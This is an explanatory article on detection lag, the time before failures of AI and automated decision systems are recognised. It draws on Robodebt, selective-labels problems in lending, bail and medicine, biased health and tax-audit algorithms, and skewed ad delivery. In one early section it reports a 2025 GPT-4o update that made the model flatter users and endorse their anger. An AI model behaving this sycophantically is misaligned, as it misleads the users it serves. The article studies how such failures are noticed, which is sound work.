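# Detection lag: why AI failures can run for months or years before anyone acts

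## What detection lag is and why its causes are disputed

Detection lag is the time between when an AI or automated decision system begins to cause harm and when someone who can act on that harm, or make it public, recognises it as a failure of the system. It can last days or years.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by 27 April, and the company started restoring the previous version the next day.

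Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government began to pilot in April 2015, demanded money from welfare recipients based on an averaged estimate of their income that was neither accurate nor lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its 2023 report that heavy public criticism had built up by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

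### Five dates and two lags

A failure has at least five dates worth recording. Onset is the day the harm begins. The first signal is the day anyone encounters evidence of it, for example when a claimant receives a letter they can't make sense of. Recognition is the day someone able to act on the failure or publicise it understands that the system is at fault, rather than the claimant or a careless clerk. Exposure is the day the public learns of the failure, and correction is the day the harm ends. Detection lag is the time from onset to recognition, and correction lag is the time from recognition to correction.

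The dates don't always fall in that order. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, so the first signal came before the onset. When a journalist identifies a fault and publishes it, recognition and exposure happen almost together. If a company quietly fixes its own error, exposure may never happen.

Public health agencies already time these stages separately. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days from the emergence of an outbreak to its detection, one day to notify the responsible authority, and seven more to complete a set of early responses. "Detection" there means the first record in any system, which is closer to a first signal, and notification is closer to recognition. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, timed 41 health events in five countries.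 Diseases carried by insects and ticks took a median of 38 days to detect and 4 to respond to, while outbreaks from food or water took 1 day to detect and 17 to respond to. Each group had only five events, so the figures are only illustrative, but a single total would have hidden that the delays arose at different stages. The method also works at scale. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, applied it to 1,435 events in Thailand and found that half met all three targets.

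*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI failures, and lists the question of when an incident begins and ends among the field's unsolved problems. Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definition many policymakers follow, counts an incident only once harm has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near misses. The same event can therefore have different start dates in different records.

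Onset, the day the harm begins, is usually the hardest date to establish. It differs from the launch date, because a system may run for some time before it does damage, and from the date of the first news story. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) dated each incident in its collection by the day the harm began where the records gave one, and otherwise by the date under which a database listed it. The records gave a starting date for fewer than half of the incidents (4,276 of 9,001). Where both dates existed, the median gap between them was 117 days, though a database listing is not the same as recognition.

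An invented case shows how far the two lags can diverge.

| Day | Event | Date in the failure's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | A council's new software starts to cut housing benefit because it counts some wages twice | Onset |
| 4 March 2024 | A tenant telephones to ask why the payment has fallen | First signal |
| 12 March 2024 | A benefits manager checks twenty cuts against payslips and finds the double counting | Recognition |
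| 3 February 2025 | A local newspaper prints the story | Exposure |
| 12 September 2025 | The council switches the software off | Correction |

The detection lag is 11 days and the correction lag is 549 days. The manager knew almost at once, but the council had a contract to honour and had already spent the savings. Someone who learned of the case from the newspaper might well conclude that the council had failed to notice for eleven months.

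The longer delay can come before or after detection. Counting from its pilot, Robodebt had a detection lag of at most about twenty months and a correction lag of nearly three years. Oregon's Department of Human Services spent four years on a trial of software that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to stop the trial two weeks after an Associated Press story. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) describe the Oregon case in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, which traces 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms from discovery to what they call "death".

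Redress can take far longer than correction. The largest Robodebt settlement was approved only in June 2026. By then the programme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied never reviewed the decisions their abandoned systems had made.

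### Harm as a rate multiplied by a time

In the simplest model, total harm is the rate of wrong decisions multiplied by the time for which they continue:

H = r × T, where T = detection lag + correction lag.

Suppose the council's software makes 40 wrong cuts a week. Over 560 days, or 80 weeks, that comes to 3,200. About 63 of them happen before the manager discovers the problem and 3,137 after. Halving the detection lag would have spared about 31 households, while halving the correction lag would have spared nearly 1,570.

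The same calculation gives a rough picture of Robodebt, which unlawfully claimed almost A$2 billion from 433,000 people, according to InDaily SA's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Spread over the 55 months from pilot to correction, that is about 7,900 people and A$36 million a month. The true rate was lower at first and higher later because the government expanded the scheme after the pilot. When the rate changes like this, the harm has to be added up period by period. The formula also ignores that some wrong decisions are worse than others.

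A failure with a short lag can still be large. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time of the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could affect far more people than Robodebt ever did, even if a fawning answer does most of them much less damage than a false debt. The error rate can also affect the lag. A system that wrongs half the people it deals with will probably attract attention quickly, while one that wrongs one person in a thousand does less harm each week but may go on for much longer.

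### How anyone can tell that a decision is wrong

Checking a prediction requires a label, which is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a claimant cheated. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraudster, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but didn't. Many systems produce a risk score instead of a yes or no. The score is a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of an event such as fraud or illness. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on real people or real work, whether or not it built the system. It decides how high a score must be before anything happens.

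An office might have 10,000 claimants, of whom 100 are cheating. If it investigates the 500 with the highest scores and catches 60 cheats, the other 440 people investigated are false positives, and the 40 cheats it missed are false negatives. The office can count the false positives because each investigation produces a label, but it can't count the false negatives because nobody investigates the remaining 9,500 claimants.

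A common measure of a risk score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two fraudsters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest people score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraudster scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fraudster and an honest person, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating AUROC requires labels. Because it measures only the ranking, a model with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false positives when the event is rare.

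Robodebt calculated debts without a risk score of this kind or machine learning. The Royal Commission called it "a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI but ruled it out after Data61, part of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough. Anton van den Hengel, who directed the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), insisted that the faults lay in human decisions, which automation had magnified.

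Such cases still count as evidence about detection lag, because much of the lag depends on the organisation around a system: who sees the outcomes, who has to measure them, and what happens to complaints. Those conditions can be the same whether the software applies a rule an official wrote or a pattern it learned from data. Johnson and colleagues included both kinds of software among their 40 cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations about automated decisions in general, asking the government to publish business rules and algorithms and to consider a body to audit them.

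Robodebt is good evidence about institutions but poor evidence about whether statistical monitoring works, because it used a fixed rule, which a lawyer can read and which stays the same until a person changes it. A learned model can lose accuracy when the world changes, even if nobody touches the software, and its errors may follow no rule that a reader could find.

### Silent failures

A silent failure sets off no alarm in its operator's monitoring, though the people it hurts may notice immediately. Even operators with extensive automated monitoring rely on people to report failures. Sidhu and colleagues, citing Yan and colleagues (2025), report that humans raised 38.3% of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services.

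Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. This figure can't be taken as a general rate because the cases come from court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, and two of Bajaj's six classes of failure are silent by definition.

Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of silence is more useful than the percentage. In "incidental" blindness, none of the checks the operator runs reacts to the failure, but a check built from the system's existing signals would. In "structural" blindness, no check built from those signals would react, so detecting the failure requires a new source of information.

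The flattering GPT-4o update was an unmonitored failure. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and it began adding such tests after the rollback. An employer that rejects applicants on a model's advice has a harder problem, because it never sees how those people would have done the job and can't find out from its own records.

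Whether a failure counts as undetectable depends on whose information is considered. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used open-source library for training language models, which corrupted the training while every training measure looked healthy. A contributor still found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, in which case discovery depends entirely on reports from those affected. Undetectable failures therefore call for information from outside the system, while unmonitored ones call for a check that somebody already knows how to build.

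### Five competing explanations

The causes of long lags are disputed partly because few cases have all five dates on record, and the choice of date changes the diagnosis. In the Robodebt case, if recognition came in November 2019, officials failed to see the fault for four and a half years, but if it came by the end of 2016, the fault was known for most of that time and the government carried on anyway. Undiscovered failures are also missing from the record. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a lack of recorded incidents is "absence of evidence" and doesn't prove that a type of harm is not occurring.

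Five explanations have some support. The first is that nobody observes the outcomes, so errors leave no record. The second is that the evidence is available, but no law, regulator or customer makes deployers measure it. The third is that people report the errors early, but those in charge dismiss the complaints. The fourth, from critics of secrecy, is that deployers hide their systems, so the people affected do not know that an algorithm judged them and outsiders cannot test it. The fifth, which conflicts with the other four, is that most failures may surface quickly and the notorious slow cases may be exceptions.

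## The view that errors stay hidden because outcomes are never observed

The statistical explanation for long detection lags is that a wrong decision can prevent the event that would have proved it wrong. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. On this view, even a careful deployer with honest staff and good software could run a harmful system indefinitely without noticing, because no record of the harm would exist.

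### What a lender can see

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. Let X be what a lender knows about an applicant, S its decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and Y the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The lender observes Y only when S = 1, so its records let it estimate P(Y | X, S = 1), the chance of default among approved applicants with a given X. To judge its decisions, it needs P(Y | X), the chance of default among all applicants with that X. The two are equal only if, among applicants with the same X, approval is unrelated to whether they would default.

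Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Refused | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The lender can fill in only the top row. It sees 35 defaults among 700 loans, an error rate of 5%. But its rejections of 240 good applicants were also errors, so it got 275 of its 1,000 decisions wrong, a true error rate of 27.5%.

Suppose a faulty update makes the software stricter, so it refuses another 100 people, of whom 90 would have repaid. The lender makes 600 loans and sees 25 defaults. Its visible error rate falls to 4.2% while its true error rate rises to 35.5%. A manager watching the default rate would probably mistake the fault for an improvement.

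Waiting doesn't help, because each month adds more approved borrowers to the records and no refused ones. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that retrained its model on its own loans over 500 rounds. Judged on past loans, the model appeared to let in about 1% defaulters, when the true figure was about 21%. The model improved as the data grew, but it never matched one trained on every applicant's outcomes.

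They also had a sample of real loans approved without regard to the model's advice, which most researchers in the field lack. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the usual way. Testing a credit model only on the usual borrowers gave an AUROC that was off by about 0.12.

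Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, list studies of the same problem outside lending, in hiring, child welfare, laboratory testing, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

### Warnings that erase their own evidence

Even a recorded outcome can mislead if the prediction changed it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors prevent the fall with fluids and steroids, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

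Such a system looks less accurate the better it works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations in which the model's real accuracy stayed constant. When warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of true cases that the model appeared to catch was wrong by about 40%, and the share of its alarms that appeared correct was wrong by about 65%. A hospital that trusted those figures might switch off a tool that was saving lives. If it instead expected the figures to fall, it would struggle to spot a real decline in accuracy.

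A model can also harm patients while its measured performance holds steady or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. They now die earlier than before, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUROC holds steady or rises. The paper shows that a rising AUROC can accompany either benefit or harm, depending on whom doctors treated before the model arrived and whether they now treat high-risk or low-risk patients.

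Retraining can make this worse. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model gives a certain group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital's rule denies a form of life support to anyone below 10%. The patients die without it, and when the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the group's predicted chance of survival drops to zero.

Fraud checks have a similar problem. If analysts at the benefits office described earlier check its files, they will find that the software flagged every known cheat, a success rate of 100%. The true rate is 60%, because the software missed 40 of the 100 cheats. If the office then trains a new model on those files, that model will look for more people like the 60 the old software caught. Any welfare fraud score that decides who will be investigated risks the same error in measurement. *Performative Prediction with Selective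 Labels* (2026) gives a simplified mathematical example in which every model the deployer could choose accepts only one type of person, and everyone accepted turns out well, so the data always confirm the choice.

### From medical tests to bail hearings

Medical researchers encountered this problem decades before machine learning researchers did and called it verification bias. Men usually have a prostate biopsy only if their blood level of a protein called PSA exceeds a threshold, so doctors know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only people with a positive result on a first test receive the definitive test, the first test will seem to miss fewer sick people and raise more false alarms than it really does.

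Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. It assumes that, among people with the same first result, those who did not have the definitive test are sick at the same rate as those who did. The correction requires that some people with negative first results have the definitive test, and that enough of them turn out to be sick. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that it fails when few such cases are known.

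Researchers often overlooked the bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had the bias without their authors noticing. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Missing outcomes can't fully explain this oversight, because the researchers knew which patients they had left untested, even without knowing how those patients had fared.

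Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, brought the idea into machine learning through American bail decisions. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have skipped the hearing. Judges also notice things that aren't in the file, such as behavior in the courtroom, so two defendants with identical files may differ in ways that affect both the decision and the outcome. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, faced this problem when they compared an algorithm with judges. When the algorithm would have released someone whom a judge had jailed, they had no outcome to show which was right.

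*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores to help decide who is released before trial. The difficulty also extends to any new AI system that advises people, because the data for judging the system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

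### A heart model that ranked untested patients backwards

Selective labels can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a case in which the labels seem to have reversed a model's ranking.

The study was about acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Doctors look for signs of it on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but they can confirm it only by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Schubert and colleagues used records from an urban hospital's emergency department. The patient had a catheterisation within ten days in 2,437 visits, and had neither a catheterisation in that period nor a stress test in 65,854.

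Schubert and colleagues trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models did well on catheterised patients held out from training, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted major cardiac events, a category that covers heart damage and death, within 30 days. The AUROCs for these patients were 0.381 to 0.478. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients who came to harm tended to have lower risk scores than those who didn't.

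The proposed mechanism depends on two facts. Some forms of the syndrome show up clearly on an ECG, while others, such as unstable angina, may leave it looking normal. Doctors also decide whom to test partly from evidence that the model never receives, such as chest pain and blood tests. In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of patients with a normal ECG have disease that an ECG can't detect, as do 10% of those with an abnormal one. Doctors test 90% of the patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 90% of those with hidden disease, because their symptoms are worrying, and 5% of the rest.

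| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With disease that shows on an ECG | 0 | 300 |
| With hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| Tested | 135 | 900 |
| Sick among the tested | 90 (67%) | 360 (40%) |
| Sick among the untested | 10 of 865 (1%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns, correctly for them, that a normal ECG means higher risk. That pattern is badly wrong for the untested patients. Statisticians call testing a "collider" here because the ECG and the symptoms each separately lead to it. The two will be linked among tested patients even if they are unrelated in the population, because a tested patient with a normal ECG usually had some other reason to be tested.

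Schubert and colleagues' simulation suggests that the reversal needs both hidden disease and targeted testing. With hidden disease making up 70% of cases, the AUROC among untested patients stayed above 0.5 when testing was close to random and fell to 0.38 when it was fully targeted by doctors. A standard correction, which gives more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resemble those of untested ones, made no difference. Weights that also used the doctors' extra information restored the AUROC to 0.638, but a real hospital would rarely have all that information on file.

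They checked the explanation on a second dataset, of patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their arteries examined. They trained separate models on these patients for different forms of the syndrome, then applied them to the untested patients at the first hospital. The models for three kinds of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk. These results fit the theory well, but one of the three kinds of heart attack fits less well. Like unstable angina, it can leave the ECG normal, yet its model scored 0.680.

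The substitute outcome is the study's main weakness. A missed case of the syndrome doesn't always lead to a cardiac event, and an event can have other causes. The scores above 0.74 were also for predicting surgery, while those below 0.48 were for predicting later harm. The Chongqing models allow a fairer comparison because Schubert and colleagues scored them on cardiac events in both groups. The unstable angina model scored 0.402 among catheterised patients, already worse than chance, and 0.310 among untested patients. Some of the reversal therefore probably comes from the change of outcome rather than from selection.

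Even so, a hospital that monitored such a model with confirmed diagnoses would see an AUROC of about 0.75 month after month. It could discover the problem only by following up the patients it had sent home.

### What it costs to see the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. If a lender approves a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores, the outcomes of those loans represent what would happen across all applicants. The lender doesn't need a theory about why people were refused, but the method costs money. Going by the default rates above, about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, some 530 more than if it had chosen borrowers in its usual way. Those extra defaults would have cost about $200,000 if nothing was recovered and the average loan was $375, as Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit calculations.

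Random assignment is harder to accept in other fields. Few courts would release defendants by lottery. A hospital can withhold a model's warnings from randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on the warnings, withholding them may put those patients at risk. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a proper trial, which assigns whole hospital units to work with or without the model, can take several years. Patients and treatments may have changed by then.

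Random audits are less disruptive because they check decisions afterwards without changing them. Pinterest uses a model to pass some items automatically and send others to human reviewers. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company audits a sample of the passed items and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50. Pinterest used this method to estimate that the model missed about 13% of the low-quality items in the stream it handled. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining a model without accounting for how its labels were collected can amplify its blind spots.

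Audits become expensive when errors are rare. The benefits office left 9,500 claimants uninvestigated, 40 of whom were cheating. If it audits a random 2% of them, or 190 people, it will find an average of 0.8 cheats. There is about a 45% chance that it will find none and conclude that it misses nobody. If it finds one, it will estimate that it misses 45% of all cheats, and if it finds two, 63%, when the true figure is 40%. To find ten cheats on average, it would have to audit 2,375 people, nearly five times as many as it investigates now, and almost all of them would be honest.

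Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which requires no new decisions and relies on differences between strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to return to court. If the algorithm jailed the 20 it considers most dangerous from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, 70 would remain. If only 8 of them failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same rate of release.

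The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to judges at random. It also can't show what would have happened to the people whom even the lenient judge jailed, had they been released. Automation may make the comparison impossible, since a lender that applies one model to every applicant has no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests using agreement between experts instead. When experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, that decision can stand in for the missing outcome. This works if the experts are right, but the model will also learn any prejudice they share.

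A deployer that can't obtain any more outcomes can still calculate a range for its error rate. The lender in the example knows of 35 bad loans and 300 refusals. It made 35 errors in 1,000 decisions if every refusal was right and 335 if every refusal was wrong, so its true error rate is between 3.5% and 33.5%. This calculation is free and requires no assumptions, but the range is as wide as the share of people refused.

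Narrowing the range requires assumptions, which may be false. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would default at least as often as approved ones, the upper limit drops only to 32%. If it assumes they would default at least six times as often, the limit drops to 24.5%, below the true figure of 27.5%. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply the same logic to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They get a single answer instead of a range only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to what it is, and that every kind of person has some chance of having their outcome observed. They also warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes could mislead regulators enforcing the European Union's AI Act, which requires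 "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems.

Guesses about how refused applicants would have behaved can help or hurt. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on the assumption that every refused applicant would have defaulted, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.67. When they instead used an existing model's scores to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, and used those estimates only to evaluate a model, the typical error in its measured AUROC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. This method requires the lender to keep data on people it turned away, which raises privacy questions. Label-free estimation, which estimates a model's performance from its inputs and outputs alone, also relies on assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

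### Wrongful refusals and wrongful debts

The statistical explanation works best for wrongful refusals. A rejected loan applicant may feel wronged and complain, but neither the applicant nor the lender can prove that the loan would have been repaid. Rejected job candidates and defendants jailed for months before trial face the same problem.

Wrongful debts are different because whether someone owes money is a fact about the past, and demanding payment doesn't destroy the evidence. The government may not have had the correct income figures in its files, but people who received a Robodebt notice knew what they had earned, and a payslip could show that the averaged figure was wrong. Selective labels could explain why the scheme missed people who really had been overpaid, but not why it kept pursuing people who hadn't, especially after the public criticism of 2016.

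Many cases fall in between. A patient sent home with a missed heart condition may later appear in another hospital's records or in a death register, so the outcome is recorded, but the first hospital has to look for it. Someone who gets away with benefit fraud knows the truth but has a strong reason not to reveal it.

Even for refusals, unobserved outcomes explain less of the delay than they first appear to. The lender doesn't know how many of its 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, but it knows how many it rejected, so it could work out the range of possible error in a few minutes. It could also pay to narrow that range by approving some loans at random, as Monedo did. Kozodoi and colleagues knew of only one earlier group of researchers with comparable data. If few lenders collect such data, their wrongful refusals stay hidden partly because nobody has been willing to pay to find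 them.

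## Harms that show only in aggregate statistics or as missed opportunities

When a platform never shows someone a job advertisement, an employer never invites them to interview, or a hospital never offers them extra nursing, they have nothing to report because, unlike a rejected loan applicant, they receive no refusal. Other people know that a system has selected them, for a tax audit for example, but not that it selects people like them more often. In both situations the evidence is a difference between groups, and usually only the deployer has the records needed to calculate it.

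### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose an employer's software selects 10% of younger applicants for interview and 8% of older ones. An older person who applies for 100 such jobs can expect 8 interviews instead of 10. Luck alone could easily explain the difference, because the number of interviews typically varies by about three either way.

Finding the gap reliably means comparing large groups. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

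n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 10% and 8%, n is 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group.

An employer with 500 applicants a year in each group would need more than six years to collect 6,400 applicants. If it ran the test after one year, it would have about a 20% chance of finding the gap. If older people were only a tenth of all applicants, the test would need about 16,400 applicants in total. A vendor whose software serves thousands of employers could reach that number far sooner, but only if it knew the applicants' ages.

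A gap doesn't prove error either. The older applicants might have had less relevant experience, in which case 8% could be the right rate. To show that the system is at fault, a researcher needs a second measure, such as how ill the patients were or how much tax people owed.

### Patients who cost less than they should

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, with a large hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

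At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap largely to barriers to care and to the relationship between Black patients and the health system.

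To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This correction is idealized, because the swaps used illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illness, 26.7% of its top group were Black, compared with 14.1% for a similar model trained to predict cost.

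Whether the gap was an error depends on what the score was for. It predicted spending almost equally well for both groups: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But they object that the algorithm's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and by that standard it ranked Black patients too low.

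This helps to explain why nobody noticed. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, but only on how accurately they predicted costs, which could not reveal the problem. Doctors saw the patients and could depart from the score, but they changed the pattern very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

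The hospital had the scores, the diagnoses and the patients' race on file. The manufacturer had national data and, after hearing the results, confirmed them on 3.7 million patients. Changing the label to a mixture of health and cost then removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. The scores dated from 2015 at the latest, and the researchers submitted their paper in March 2019, so the bias went unrecognised for at least three years and probably longer. In Bajaj's terms the blindness was incidental, because a check built from existing records would have found the bias. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would run such basic audits before a product "touches a real patient".

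### Tax audits by an agency that doesn't record race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race, so its staff could not look up audit rates by race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. According to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2023), they had access because Treasury economists wanted to apply a federal order on equity to the audit programme.

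The researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black. They tested their assumptions on a subset of taxpayers who had stated their race in other government records. Because they were working from probabilities, they could give the disparity only as a range, and they found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

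Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims and faced 43% of the audits, The Washington Times (2023) reported. To test whether this was because Black claimants had underreported more tax, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had assigned at random for research, which avoided the selective labels problem in ordinary audits. They divided claimants into ten bands by the amount of tax underreported, and Black claimants faced more audits in every band.

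The main cause seems to have been the IRS's policy choice to use its principal model for these audits to find overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Claimants who hid business income tended to owe the most, and those who owed the most were disproportionately not Black, but overclaimed credits made up only part of what they owed. Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming for children. In simulations, a model designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while one designed to find the most unpaid tax selected them less often.

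An official could defend the narrower aim because auditing business income costs more per case, but the gap was larger than differences in overclaiming would explain. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data may have predicted less well for some groups than for others, though the IRS keeps its model confidential.

The researchers found similar results across tax years 2010 to 2018. The study became public in January 2023, about twelve years after people filed the first of those returns. In 2019, a researcher named Bloomquist had already noted that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black. That was suggestive, but it couldn't show whether the IRS audited Black and White taxpayers differently within a county.

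### Advertisements that some people never see

Even when an advertiser asks a platform to show a job advertisement to everyone, the platform's software selects who sees it, largely by predicting who will respond. People who don't see the advertisement can't know what they missed. But outsiders can test the software by buying advertisements themselves.

Global Witness, a campaign group, placed real job ads on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the mechanic ad and 75% of those who saw the pilot ad. Women made up 95% of those who saw the nursery nurse ad and 77% of those who saw the psychologist ad. The pictures and wording were also neutral, according to a Dutch lawyer interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

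Housing advertisements have had more scrutiny. In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the Justice Department and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement is running, the system adjusts bids to bring the audience closer to the mix of eligible users, weighted by how many advertisements they usually see. If that mix is half men and half women but an advertisement's views are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men.

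Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with Meta's system for reducing discrimination switched on for one advertisement in each pair. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of viewers, so the auditors used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which they could infer race from location. Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With the system on, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The auditors had to estimate the baseline from the average of the corrected advertisements, which makes the system look more effective, but the raw audience shares also changed. The audience for a hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% with it.

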